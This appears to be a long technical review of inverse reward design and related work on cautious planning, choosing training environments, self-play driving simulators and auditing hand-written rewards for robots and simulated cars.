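The 2017 worst-case planner worked on a grid with known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) introduced PG-BROIL, a cautious method for robots that move continuously in environments with unknown dynamics. PG-BROIL extends BROIL, an earlier method that used linear programming and required discrete states and known dynamics.

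PG-BROIL measures risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst part of a distribution. At α = 0.9, this is the average over the worst 10%. The method maximises

λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

At λ = 1, the robot plans with the average reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the bad outcomes.

One task shows how this differs from other measures. Javed and colleagues simulate a robot as a single moving point. It can reach its goal faster by crossing a grey region, but the region's effect on its reward is unknown.

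| Effect on reward | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

(The printed reward formula subtracts this quantity, which would turn −500 into a bonus, but the surrounding text treats it as a loss.)

The average effect is +5, so a robot that plans with the average reward crosses. Value at risk, which the 2017 planner approximates, is the threshold at which the worst 10% of outcomes begins. Here it is 0, and it would still be 0 if the −500 were −5,000. CVaR averages the two worst outcomes and is −270. Suppose crossing exposes the robot to the effect once, and a detour scores −10 under every reward. Crossing then scores 5λ − 270(1 − λ), so the robot takes the detour unless λ is above about 0.945.

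Under the 2017 planner, a sample of ten rewards would include the −500 about 40% of the time, and a sample of a hundred would include it almost every time. With CVaR, a larger sample only improves the estimate of the same number, and the engineer controls the robot's caution through α and λ.

To train the robot, PG-BROIL uses policy gradients, a standard technique that tries out the current policy and makes the actions that worked well more likely. After each round of trials, the software scores the same trajectories under every candidate reward, finds the rewards under which the policy does worst, and gives them more weight in the next update. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, a reward in the worst tail has 11 times the weight of an equally probable reward outside it. The method therefore needs more computation than ordinary training but no additional experience, and it never has to solve a separate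 planning problem for each reward, which is the main reason it could be applied beyond gridworlds.

Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL on three tasks, using probabilities they had set by hand. One was the grey-region task. The others were balancing a pole on a cart, where the value of each position was uncertain, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, where one area had an 80% chance of a bonus and a 10% chance of a penalty. Lower values of λ made the robots more cautious in all three tasks. Training became unstable close to λ = 0, and in the grey-region task a robot trained at λ = 0 did worse than one trained at λ = 0.2 in both average reward and CVaR.

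In further tests, the software used a method called Bayesian REX to infer the rewards from people's preferences between demonstrations. The most informative comparison is with a robot that plans with the average reward under the same posterior, because the two differ only in how cautiously they plan.

| Task | Average result | Average reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish collection | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
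| Rubbish collection | Steps in forbidden region | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm with two joints | Steps in uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Arm with two joints | Steps at target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

The rubbish-collecting robot had learned from only three pairs of demonstrations, all by one of the researchers. The average reward gave about as much weight to staying in the permitted region as to collecting rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Some of the candidate rewards penalised the permitted region, so a policy that also had to do well under those had to pick up rubbish. Caution can therefore improve performance on the task itself.

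The arm task closely resembles the original lava problem. No demonstration entered the uncertain region, so its weight in the posterior ranged from −1 to +1. The average weight was positive and led the arm into the region, while PG-BROIL mostly avoided it. The difference in time at the target was small compared with the variation between trials. The researchers also gave the robot a feature that marked the uncertain region, much as the proof-of-concept Lavaland robots had an indicator for lava.

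PG-BROIL also scored 23.9 on average in the Atari game *Boxing*, where no other method exceeded 1.7. For that game and for rubbish collection, Javed and colleagues reported results for the value of λ that worked best, which gives their method some advantage. A user with a new task would have to choose λ without knowing the results.

None of these posteriors came from a written reward. Javed and colleagues mention IRD as a possible source, and their method would work with an IRD posterior, since it needs only a list of rewards and their probabilities. But someone would first have to compute that list. A preference between two demonstrations is much easier to use than a written reward, because its normalising constant has only two terms and both trajectories already exist.

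### Choosing environments for demonstrations

In work that first appeared in 2022, Kleine Buening and colleagues also applied the idea of choosing environments to continuous control, using demonstrations. They developed two versions of their method. The version that found the goals and lava in a maze keeps a full posterior over rewards, and they recommend it only for simple problems with a finite number of states because it requires a lot of computation.

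For continuous movement, the method replaces the posterior with a few point estimates. The software learns one reward from the demonstrations in each environment and a joint reward from all the demonstrations. It then looks for the environment where behaviour trained on the joint reward does worst, on average, according to the separate rewards. Disagreement among the estimates serves as a rough measure of uncertainty.

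They tested this version in a continuous maze and on three simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. For each task, they made 20 environments for demonstrations and another 10 for testing by adding walls to the maze or by changing gravity and the robots' bodies. Every method learned from 50 expert trajectories. The test results, given with standard errors, are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

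| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

In all four tasks, learning from several chosen environments led to higher scores than learning from one. The evidence that the choice of environments matters is weaker. Chosen environments led to higher scores than random ones in the maze and on Swimmer, but the standard errors are large, and random environments did slightly better on the other two robots. Much of the improvement probably comes from the variety of environments. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions without learning a reward scored 130, well above every method in the table.

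To choose environments, the software also has to train a number of policies proportional to the number of candidate environments and to the square of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds quadruples the training. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest considering only some of the environments in each round.

### Batches of environments on a grid

In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), Panagiotis Liampas combined the queries of *Active Inverse Reward Design* with several environments and a cautious planner. Liampas tested the method on a 12×12 grid in which every square except the walls and goals has a list of numerical features.

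The robot groups environments into batches as it encounters them. For each batch, the software selects queries, and the designer answers each one separately for every environment. The software updates the posterior after every answer and carries the result to the next batch. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, but the posterior did not converge on a single reward, probably because a reward that works well in one environment may do badly in another.

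With queries in only one environment, the robot came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward. With batches of five environments, it found the true reward after 30 answers when there were five queries per batch, and after 15 when there was one. With batches of ten environments, it needed only one query, which took ten answers. This is plausible because each answer was a choice among five rewards, so ten answers can supply up to 23 bits, enough in principle to pick out one candidate in several million.

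Liampas also tested what happens when new features appear. Some features were zero in every environment until later batches. The robot reached the best performance after about 40 answers. This partly addresses the earlier problem of features that never appear in training. But the software already had a place for each new feature and could measure it correctly as soon as it appeared, so the result would not extend to a robot with no sensor for lava.

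Until the designer has answered questions about a new feature, the robot relies on caution. Liampas compared planning for the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards with planning for the average reward minus 1 or 100 times its variance. Subtracting 1 times the variance gave the best balance, and it nearly halved the variance of the robot's reward while the robot was still very uncertain about the new features. A robot that weighed uncertainty too heavily tended to stay near its starting point and ignore its goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

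A program that knew the true reward answered all the queries, and limited computing power ruled out better ways of selecting them. The project shows that the parts can work together, but it tested them only in an environment about as small as IRD's original gridworlds.

### What reached continuous control

Cautious planning and the choice of environments both worked on simulated robots with continuous movement, but only in versions that did not infer a posterior from a written reward. Ratner and colleagues did make this inference for a robot arm, as did He and Dragan for a car and Jeon and colleagues for another arm. Their simulations had between three and six hand-written features and a planner that could quickly compute a good path for any reward. These results show that continuous movement alone does not prevent the method from working, though all of the simulations were far simpler than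 a real street or home.

Later research has used written rewards in more complicated simulations, including traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose management, but it doesn't model the designer or try to infer what they meant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) discourages the software from visiting situations that a trusted reference policy rarely visits. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Liu, Sun and Zheng plan for the worst reward that has a given correlation with the written one in the situations the reference policy visits. That reward can be arbitrarily bad where the reference policy never goes, which encourages the software to stay away, like the cautious robot in Lavaland. Their method achieved better worst-case results than the 2024 approach in five environments, but the engineer has to supply the reference policy and choose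 the correlation.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, come closer to inferring the designer's intentions. They start with a written reward, collect people's preferences between trajectories, and train a neural network to correct the reward where it is too generous. This produces one repaired reward rather than a posterior, partly because they think it is hard for people to supply prior probabilities over rewards. They also point out that IRD assumes the written reward already leads to nearly the best behaviour, which it doesn't in their benchmarks. In one example, self-driving cars rewarded for a high average speed block the highway's on-ramps. If the cars already did this in training, IRD would treat the blocked ramps as evidence of what the designer wanted.

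## What stayed hand-built, and what the inference cost

Most of the evidence on inferring an intended reward from a written one comes from four experiments. They differed a good deal in how the robot planned and who played the designer, but much less in where the features came from.

| | Lavaland (2017) | Active IRD (2018) | Robot arm (2018) | Highway merging (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 4, 6 or 50, depending on the condition | 20 | 4 | 6 |
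| Source of features | Hand-written indicators, or random numbers for each terrain | Random numbers, or distances to 20 objects | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| Planner | Worst-case planning on a grid | One choice among 100 flights, or value iteration on a grid | TrajOpt | Gradient-based, 200 steps |
| Dynamics | Known | Known | Known | Known and differentiable |
| Designer | Random draws, or values the researchers fixed | A program | 60 online workers | A program, then 14 roboticists |
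| True reward | Not used for scoring; the researchers counted lava entries | One of the software's own candidates | Chosen by the researchers, who showed participants its best path | Chosen by the researchers for the program; unknown for the roboticists |

Between 2017 and 2021, the planners moved from grids to continuous movement, and people began to replace programs as reward designers, but the features and dynamics barely changed. The simulator supplied exactly the measurements the reward needed, except in Lavaland's harder conditions, and every planner had an accurate model of what each action would do.

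Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called planning a bottleneck in 2017, and He and Dragan later said the number of planning problems was the main limit on their method's speed.

### The cost of proposing one scene

He and Dragan's software had to solve 32,000 planning problems to propose a single traffic scene. They report that their planner produced 157.72 trajectories per second when it worked on 500 at once, and 2.57 when it worked on one at a time. The last row below is hypothetical and assumes that each problem needs its own ten-minute run of reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator.

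| Method | Time per problem | Time for 32,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in batches of 500 | 0.006 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
| Planning one at a time | 0.39 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 minutes | 222 days |

The first result is close to the four minutes that He and Dragan measured for the whole step, and updating the probabilities presumably took some of the remaining time. Their simulated designers received nine proposals in a row, which takes about half an hour with batches, 31 hours without them, and five and a half years with reinforcement learning.

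Batching worked because every problem required the same arithmetic on different numbers. A plan for the merging car consists of a steering input and an acceleration for each of ten time steps, or 20 numbers in all. The planner starts with a guess and adjusts it 200 times. Each time, it simulates the drive, calculates how a small change in each number would alter the total reward, and changes all 20 accordingly. A processor can carry out these steps for 500 drives at once.

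The planner relies on differentiability to calculate how small changes in steering affect the reward. The reward depends on the car's position, the position depends on its heading, and the heading depends on the steering. If each of these relationships is smooth, the software can multiply their slopes to find the effect of steering on the reward. A yes-or-no penalty for hitting a cone wouldn't work, because missing the cone by one metre or by three would score zero either way, giving the planner no signal to steer further away. He and Dragan's obstacle feature is instead a bell curve around each cone, so the penalty changes gradually with distance. They note that their batch planning would not be feasible for general problems in which the dynamics or the reward are not differentiable. A robot hand pushing a cup is a likely example, because the cup doesn't move until the hand touches it.

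The other experiments reduced computation by planning in advance. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the software planned for a pool of 100 proxies before it asked any questions. To compare this with exact IRD over the full set of proxies, Mindermann and colleagues had to cut the number of candidate rewards from a million to 10,000. Exact inference scores every candidate against every proxy, which means 100 million scores for the smaller set and a trillion for the larger.

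To save computing time, He and Dragan also left each candidate's own best behaviour out of the normalising constant. Ratner and colleagues had omitted the same term. At 0.39 seconds per plan, computing it for 10,000 candidates in turn would take about 65 minutes per scene. Batching helps little within a single run, because the software chooses each candidate by changing the previous one.

He and Dragan measured the four minutes on a small cloud machine, and the 32,000 problems don't depend on each other, so ten such machines could have finished in under half a minute. The main obstacle was that the method was this fast only with a smooth, simple simulator. They wrote that running reinforcement learning inside the inference was intractable if done naively, and left open how to combine the two efficiently.

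### One policy for many rewards

He and Dragan mentioned learning a fast planner as a possible solution. They pointed to work by Schaul and colleagues (2015) on networks that take a goal as an input. If a network also takes the reward weights as an input, it can be trained once and then used to predict how the car would drive under any weights, without planning again.

Such a network now exists for simulated driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple in which up to 150 road users share each simulated world. A single policy controls all of them and learns from all their experience, an approach called self-play. The reward combines terms for reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, obeying lights and stop signs, and not accelerating or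 jerking too hard. Each road user gets different random weights on these terms and can see only its own. The policy therefore learns a range of driving styles. For example, lowering the weight on red lights makes the car more likely to run them, without further training.

Gigaflow simulates 4.4 billion steps an hour, or about 1.2 million a second, on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each step covers roughly 0.3 seconds of driving. At that rate, 32,000 one-minute drives would take about five seconds for the car alone, or just under two minutes if the policy also controlled 19 other vehicles in each scene. This estimate is rough, but it assumes drives far longer and busier than He and Dragan's ten-step merges. Training takes just under ten days and costs less than $8,000 at the per-kilometre price Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give. It is done only once, whereas the reinforcement-learning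 method in the table above takes 222 days for every proposal.

Faster simulators also allow richer scenes. He and Dragan's highway had two other cars and two cones, and they called obtaining realistic sets of scenes an open problem. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. Each training scene has 32 vehicles in an area 200 metres square, plus parked vehicles, pedestrians and changing traffic lights. The 32 vehicles react to each other, whereas the other cars on He and Dragan's highway drove at constant speed.

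A policy of this kind doesn't have to drive perfectly to be useful for IRD. The designer model is based on the behaviour the designer expected from each proxy. If the designer adjusts the weights while watching this policy drive, they are judging its behaviour, including its mistakes. The policy does need to respond to the weights, and Sisask and colleagues measured how well theirs did.

The cars responded to some weights more than others. They closely followed the input that sets how far from the centre of the lane to drive, except near the right-hand extreme. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no further difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that there is little to gain from hitting the edge once the penalty is more than very small. If so, IRD could correctly treat proxies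 of 0.3 and 0.9 as equivalent. But the policy might instead have failed to learn a distinction that matters in rare situations, such as clipping a kerb to avoid a cyclist, and the software would then learn nothing from a designer who cared about that distinction.

Collisions also depended on the other driver. Pairs of vehicles in which both had a collision penalty below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions, and in 49% of collisions at least one vehicle had such a low penalty. To predict a proxy's outcome, the software would therefore have to assume something about the rewards of everyone else on the road. He and Dragan didn't need such an assumption because the other cars in their work never reacted.

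The reward in Tartu isn't quite the weighted sum that IRD assumes, either. If a car's collision penalty is 0.5 or more, a collision ends its drive and it loses all later rewards, but with a lower penalty it drives on. A small change in the weight can change the rules as well as the score, and the designer model would have to account for this.

These policies are also hard to reproduce. On one set of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the two networks trained by Sisask and colleagues had driving scores of about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's network and had trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500. Sisask and colleagues traced the gap to several failures, some of which arose from differences between their training environment and CARLA's rules, so more training might not have closed it.

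Another problem is that a policy that has driven only among copies of itself may rely on them to cooperate, as Sisask and colleagues found. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, with 100 training maps, adding half an hour of human demonstrations reduced the rate of at-fault collisions in rule-based traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Training on 50,000 maps without demonstrations lowered it more, to 3.8%. A reward designer may misread these crashes. If the policy crashes because it relies on others to give way, a designer who raises the collision penalty is correcting the wrong thing, and IRD would treat the correction as evidence of what the designer wants.

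Most of these simulators gain speed by giving the policy a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a trade-off between speed and fidelity across driving simulators. *Pictura* (2026) reduces this trade-off by drawing the scene from each car's point of view, and it gives every car its reward weights as an input. Gigaflow has been tested only in simulation, although some of its test scenes came from recordings of real traffic.

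So repeated planning is probably no longer the main obstacle to IRD in simulated driving. But the self-play projects vary the weights to produce a mixture of drivers, not to infer what a designer meant. For their tests, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose weights that put safety first, and Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum. Adding a feature also takes more computation with a trained policy. He and Dragan's software only has to recompute the posterior and plan again, whereas a policy that has never seen the feature would need more training.

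### Features that no weight can replace

The Tartu cars also show why a faster planner still needs good features. Their reward penalised crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane that entered the junction. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found this behaviour in about 16% of them. The red-light feature is zero whether a car waits or goes around, so no weight on it can separate the two. The other weights were already at their training maximum. The researchers suggest adding a term that penalises driving through the junction while the light is red.

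Sisask and colleagues tested another rule, yielding, in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road wrongly gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. A reward for yielding would need a feature that registers whether a car has yielded, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way to compute one. IRD can't supply that feature, because every candidate reward in the posterior uses features that someone has already written.

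The definitions of IRD do allow learned features. He and Dragan's formal description lets the reward be a neural network that takes raw input. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann and colleagues suggest sharing all but the last layer of a network among the candidate rewards, so that the shared layers act as features and each candidate is still a short list of weights. Neither group tested its suggestion. The closest experiment is Lavaland's raw-observation condition, which used numbers the researchers generated themselves.

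Even with the right features, the set of candidate rewards may be too small. Mindermann and colleagues used a million candidates for 20 weights, fewer than the 1,048,576 (2²⁰) points in a grid with only two values for each weight. He and Dragan used 500 candidates for six weights, fewer than the 729 points in a grid with three values for each weight. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so a coarse set may still contain an adequate reward. The flight and grid tests could not show whether it does, because the researchers drew the true reward from the same million candidates. A human designer's reward would almost certainly fall between candidates.

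Software could in principle detect that a feature is missing. Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup through one kitchen and an empty cup through another. The kitchens are otherwise identical, and no feature measures whether the cup is full. The direct route passes close to a vase, and the detour carries a penalty of 2 for its extra length. The software has two candidate penalties for passing the vase, 1 and 3. The direct route is better by 1 under the first, and the detour is better by 1 under the second. The designer wants the detour for the full cup and the direct route for the empty one, and writes a separate reward for each kitchen.

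With β at 2.2, each candidate gives one of these choices a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so both give the pair a probability of 0.09, and the two candidates remain equally likely. If the designer had chosen at random (β = 0), the probability of the pair would have been 0.25. Three such pairs are therefore about 21 times more likely under random choice than under either candidate. If software estimated β along with the reward, its estimate of β would fall towards zero, and it could report that none of its rewards fit.

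None of the four experiments estimated β in this way, so a missing feature could have gone unnoticed. The warning is also ambiguous, because a careless designer would produce the same pattern. Asking the designer to repeat the task in the same kitchen would help distinguish the two, since someone who cares about the cup will make the same choice again and someone who is guessing often won't. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Dragan's group at Berkeley, addresses the broader problem of matching how robots represent a task to how people do.

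### How far to trust the designer

A fixed β has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. Mindermann and colleagues used a β of 0.5 with weights between −9 and 9. With weights between −1 and 1, the same simulated designer would have had a β of 4.5. An engineer therefore can't take a value of β from one project and use it in another.

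*Active Inverse Reward Design* notes in its appendix that β may need tuning to data from the application, since a value that is too low wastes information and one that is too high can lead to overfitting. For example, suppose there are two candidate rewards, and in each of four scenes the better behaviour under one is worse by 1 under the other. The designer makes three choices that favour the first candidate and one that favours the second. Each choice changes the odds by a factor of exp(β), so the four together favour the first candidate by a factor of exp(2β).

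| Assumed β | Odds in favour of the first candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 5 | 22,000 to 1 |

A designer who picks the better behaviour three times out of four has a β of about 1.1, so the middle row applies if the one dissenting choice was a typical mistake. With a β of 5, the same evidence would make the software's estimate nearly certain, leaving little reason to ask more questions. Errors of this size are quite possible, since Basu and colleagues' two estimates from real people differed by a factor of more than three.

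Tuning β can't correct a mistake that the designer makes every time, because the software treats each repetition as new evidence. For example, a roboticist who watches cars from above may be comfortable with gaps that would frighten a passenger. If each scene multiplies the odds of a low penalty for closeness by nine, ten scenes multiply them by about 3.5 billion, even though the low penalty is wrong. The later experiments still kept the basic assumption of *Inverse Reward Design* that errors are independent.

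None of those experiments could have measured such biases. The simulated designers made only random errors, and the online workers had a path to copy, so neither group could misjudge what good behaviour was. The 14 roboticists could have misjudged it, but He and Dragan had no true reward that would have revealed the mistake.

Despite the number of participants, these studies provide limited evidence about designers. Ratner and colleagues' five studies had places for 330 participants, all recruited online, and He and Dragan's had 14. About 4% of the total were robotics experts, all from one institution. None of them was designing a reward for a robot they intended to use.

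A study of professional designers might not need a known true reward. Roboticists could compare a car that follows the reward they wrote with one that follows the inferred reward, without knowing which is which. Basu and colleagues' participants made a similar comparison between two learned rewards in new traffic scenes.

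## How driving and robot rewards have been designed since (2021–2026)

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined rewards that engineers had written for their own projects, which none of the experiments on IRD did. It covered 19 papers in which researchers had trained cars to drive by reinforcement learning. The team, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to their authors for missing details. The eight groups that explained how they had designed their rewards had all started with a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

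### Driving rewards under which a crash beats staying parked

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a written reward, most of which a designer can make before training anything.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of for an outcome |
| Preference order | A worse drive scores higher than a better one |
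| Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than staying parked even when crashes are far too frequent |
| Loopholes | A trained car earns reward through behaviour nobody wanted |
| Missing outcomes | No term covers something that matters, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same thing, such as collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to help one learning algorithm |
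| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out details such as when a drive ends |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

The check on preference order is the simplest to work through. The 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator used the reward

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

At each time step, Δd is the distance gained along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms are the changes in the car's overlap with the pavement and with the other lane. Knox and colleagues scored three outcomes on a 1 km route, assuming a speed of 60 km/h and a crash that destroys the car after it has left its lane.

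| Outcome | Distance | Speed | Damage | Other lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car that crashes halfway therefore scores higher than one that never sets off. This comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher than staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game.

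The weight on damage would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times its actual value, to reverse the order. Even then, the reward could allow far too much risk. With a weight of 1,000, a crash scores −499, but driving still scores higher on average than staying parked even if the car crashes on nearly two trips out of three.

The check on risk tolerance looks for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the probability of arriving safely, that point satisfies

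G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes),

where G is the total reward. The strictest of the nine rewards came from a project called LeTS-Drive, with routes of about 40 metres. Arriving scores −31, staying parked −120 and crashing about −2,342, so p is 0.96 and the car may crash once every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the effect of speed, but the published value of p matches the figure given here.) Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. For the CARLA reward to demand a similar standard, its damage weight would have to be about two million.

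One practical reason for these low penalties is that a car crashes constantly at the start of training, and with a realistic penalty it may learn not to move. The weight on collisions is then partly a training aid. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping such aids separate from the true reward, for example by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. None of the eight closely studied papers that clearly included such aids described this separation.

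IRD would avoid one of these problems, because it infers what the designer wants from the behaviour a reward produces instead of taking the numbers literally. The best drive under the CARLA reward is still to arrive safely. In scenes where the car can easily avoid a crash, IRD would infer that the designer wants it to arrive and leave the size of the crash penalty uncertain. But in a training scene where any attempt to merge carries some risk, the best policy under the written reward takes the risk, and IRD would treat that recklessness as evidence of what the designer wants.

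Knox and colleagues mention IRD as one way of learning a reward, but note that it shares two difficulties with similar methods: someone usually still has to choose the features, and there is no apparent way to evaluate the inferred reward without knowing the true one. They suggest that their checks could help with evaluation. For instance, an engineer could discard every candidate in an IRD posterior under which a crash scores higher than staying parked. Nearly every designer knows that crashing is worse, but none of the IRD experiments put this knowledge into the prior.

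Choosing features can be hard even for something as basic as progress towards a destination. If the reward measures the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second service, but no weight on this feature would give it a higher average score. They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. For deaths, they point to the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

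### What practitioners do when they tune a reward

Published rewards show the result of tuning but not the process behind it. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design rewards and talk through their reasoning.

The task was a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

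Participants specified the reward for a simple task with four numbers. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% submitted a reward whose best policy solved the task, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward shows how this happens. It gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. In the smaller grid, the food is either three or nine steps from the water. By a rough calculation, an agent that stays at the water earns a little under 0.5 a step. An agent that goes back and forth between the food and water earns about 0.6 a step when they are three steps apart, but only about 0.4 when they are nine steps apart, because it often gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back. The best policy at nine steps is therefore to stay by the water and remain hungry.

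This is the kind of error IRD was designed to handle, since the reward works in some environments and fails in others. Booth and colleagues say their results support treating a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants. They also see a need for tools like He and Dragan's, which show designers where a reward fails.

Other results fit IRD less well. To check whether people had tuned their rewards to one algorithm, Booth and colleagues used three standard learning algorithms to retest every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward did much better than the final one with any of the three. Of the 22 people they could assess, 15 had overfit by this measure. One participant had tried a reward that led to an average of 138,092 steps without hunger over a training run, then submitted one that led to 1,031 with the same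 algorithm. Someone who chose the best reward for the algorithm they were using could still be counted as overfitting, so the test is strict.

Booth and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a larger experiment without participants. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with two values of the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. They then compared the two resulting rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07, so how well a reward worked at one setting barely predicted how well it worked at the other.

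IRD's model of the designer assumes that people choose a reward because of the nearly optimal behaviour it should produce. If they choose it because one algorithm learns quickly from it, IRD will wrongly infer a preference from a fact about the algorithm. An engineer could use the trained agent's behaviour in the model instead of nearly optimal behaviour, but would then have to repeat the training for many alternative rewards.

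The participants' comments point to another mismatch with IRD. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by comparing how good the states were. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which is why an agent may settle for a mediocre state that it can occupy indefinitely. A reward designed this way is direct evidence of how its designer ranks the states, even if it produces the wrong behaviour, but IRD uses only the behaviour. The data Booth and colleagues have published should make it possible to test which designer model better explains the rewards these participants wrote.

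### Scoring a reward against a person's preferences

The check on preference order finds a single mistake but doesn't measure how bad a reward is overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the software works out which of each pair has the higher total reward, and the score measures how well the two agree:

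TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score is again Kendall's rank correlation, so it runs from −1 to 1.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car that gets a reward of 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. They add a gamble in which the car arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes, for an average reward of 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five pairs of options, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

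If the designer changes the crash reward to −91, the gamble's expected reward drops just below zero and the score rises to 1. But driving would still beat staying parked at a crash rate of 9%. A perfect score means only that the reward ranks the compared pairs as the person did. The reward for everything else remains as uncertain as the reward for lava was in the first IRD experiments. An IRD posterior would be wide to reflect this uncertainty, which the score does not measure.

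The coefficient has a practical advantage over IRD because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every weight does not change it, and the designer does not have to choose β. It also needs no planning, since the software only adds up rewards along existing trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues proved that a standard kind of shaping that preserves the best policy also preserves the coefficient, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

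A study with 11 practitioners tested the coefficient using the Hungry Thirsty game. Participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by a supposed expert and chose which of two rewards better fitted the expert's preferences. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart comparing the rankings. They also reported much less mental effort when they had the coefficient.

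The problem was easier in this study than it usually is. The researchers ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger, rather than asking an expert, and judged the trained agents by the same measure. The coefficient participants saw was therefore close to a measure of how well each reward agreed with the final test. In a real project, someone would have to watch and rank the trajectories, and the researchers didn't count the time that would take.

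In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) made the test more realistic. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and marked the better landing in each. The practitioners saw 15 of these pairs, along with the total reward for each clip, but only six practitioners also saw the coefficient.

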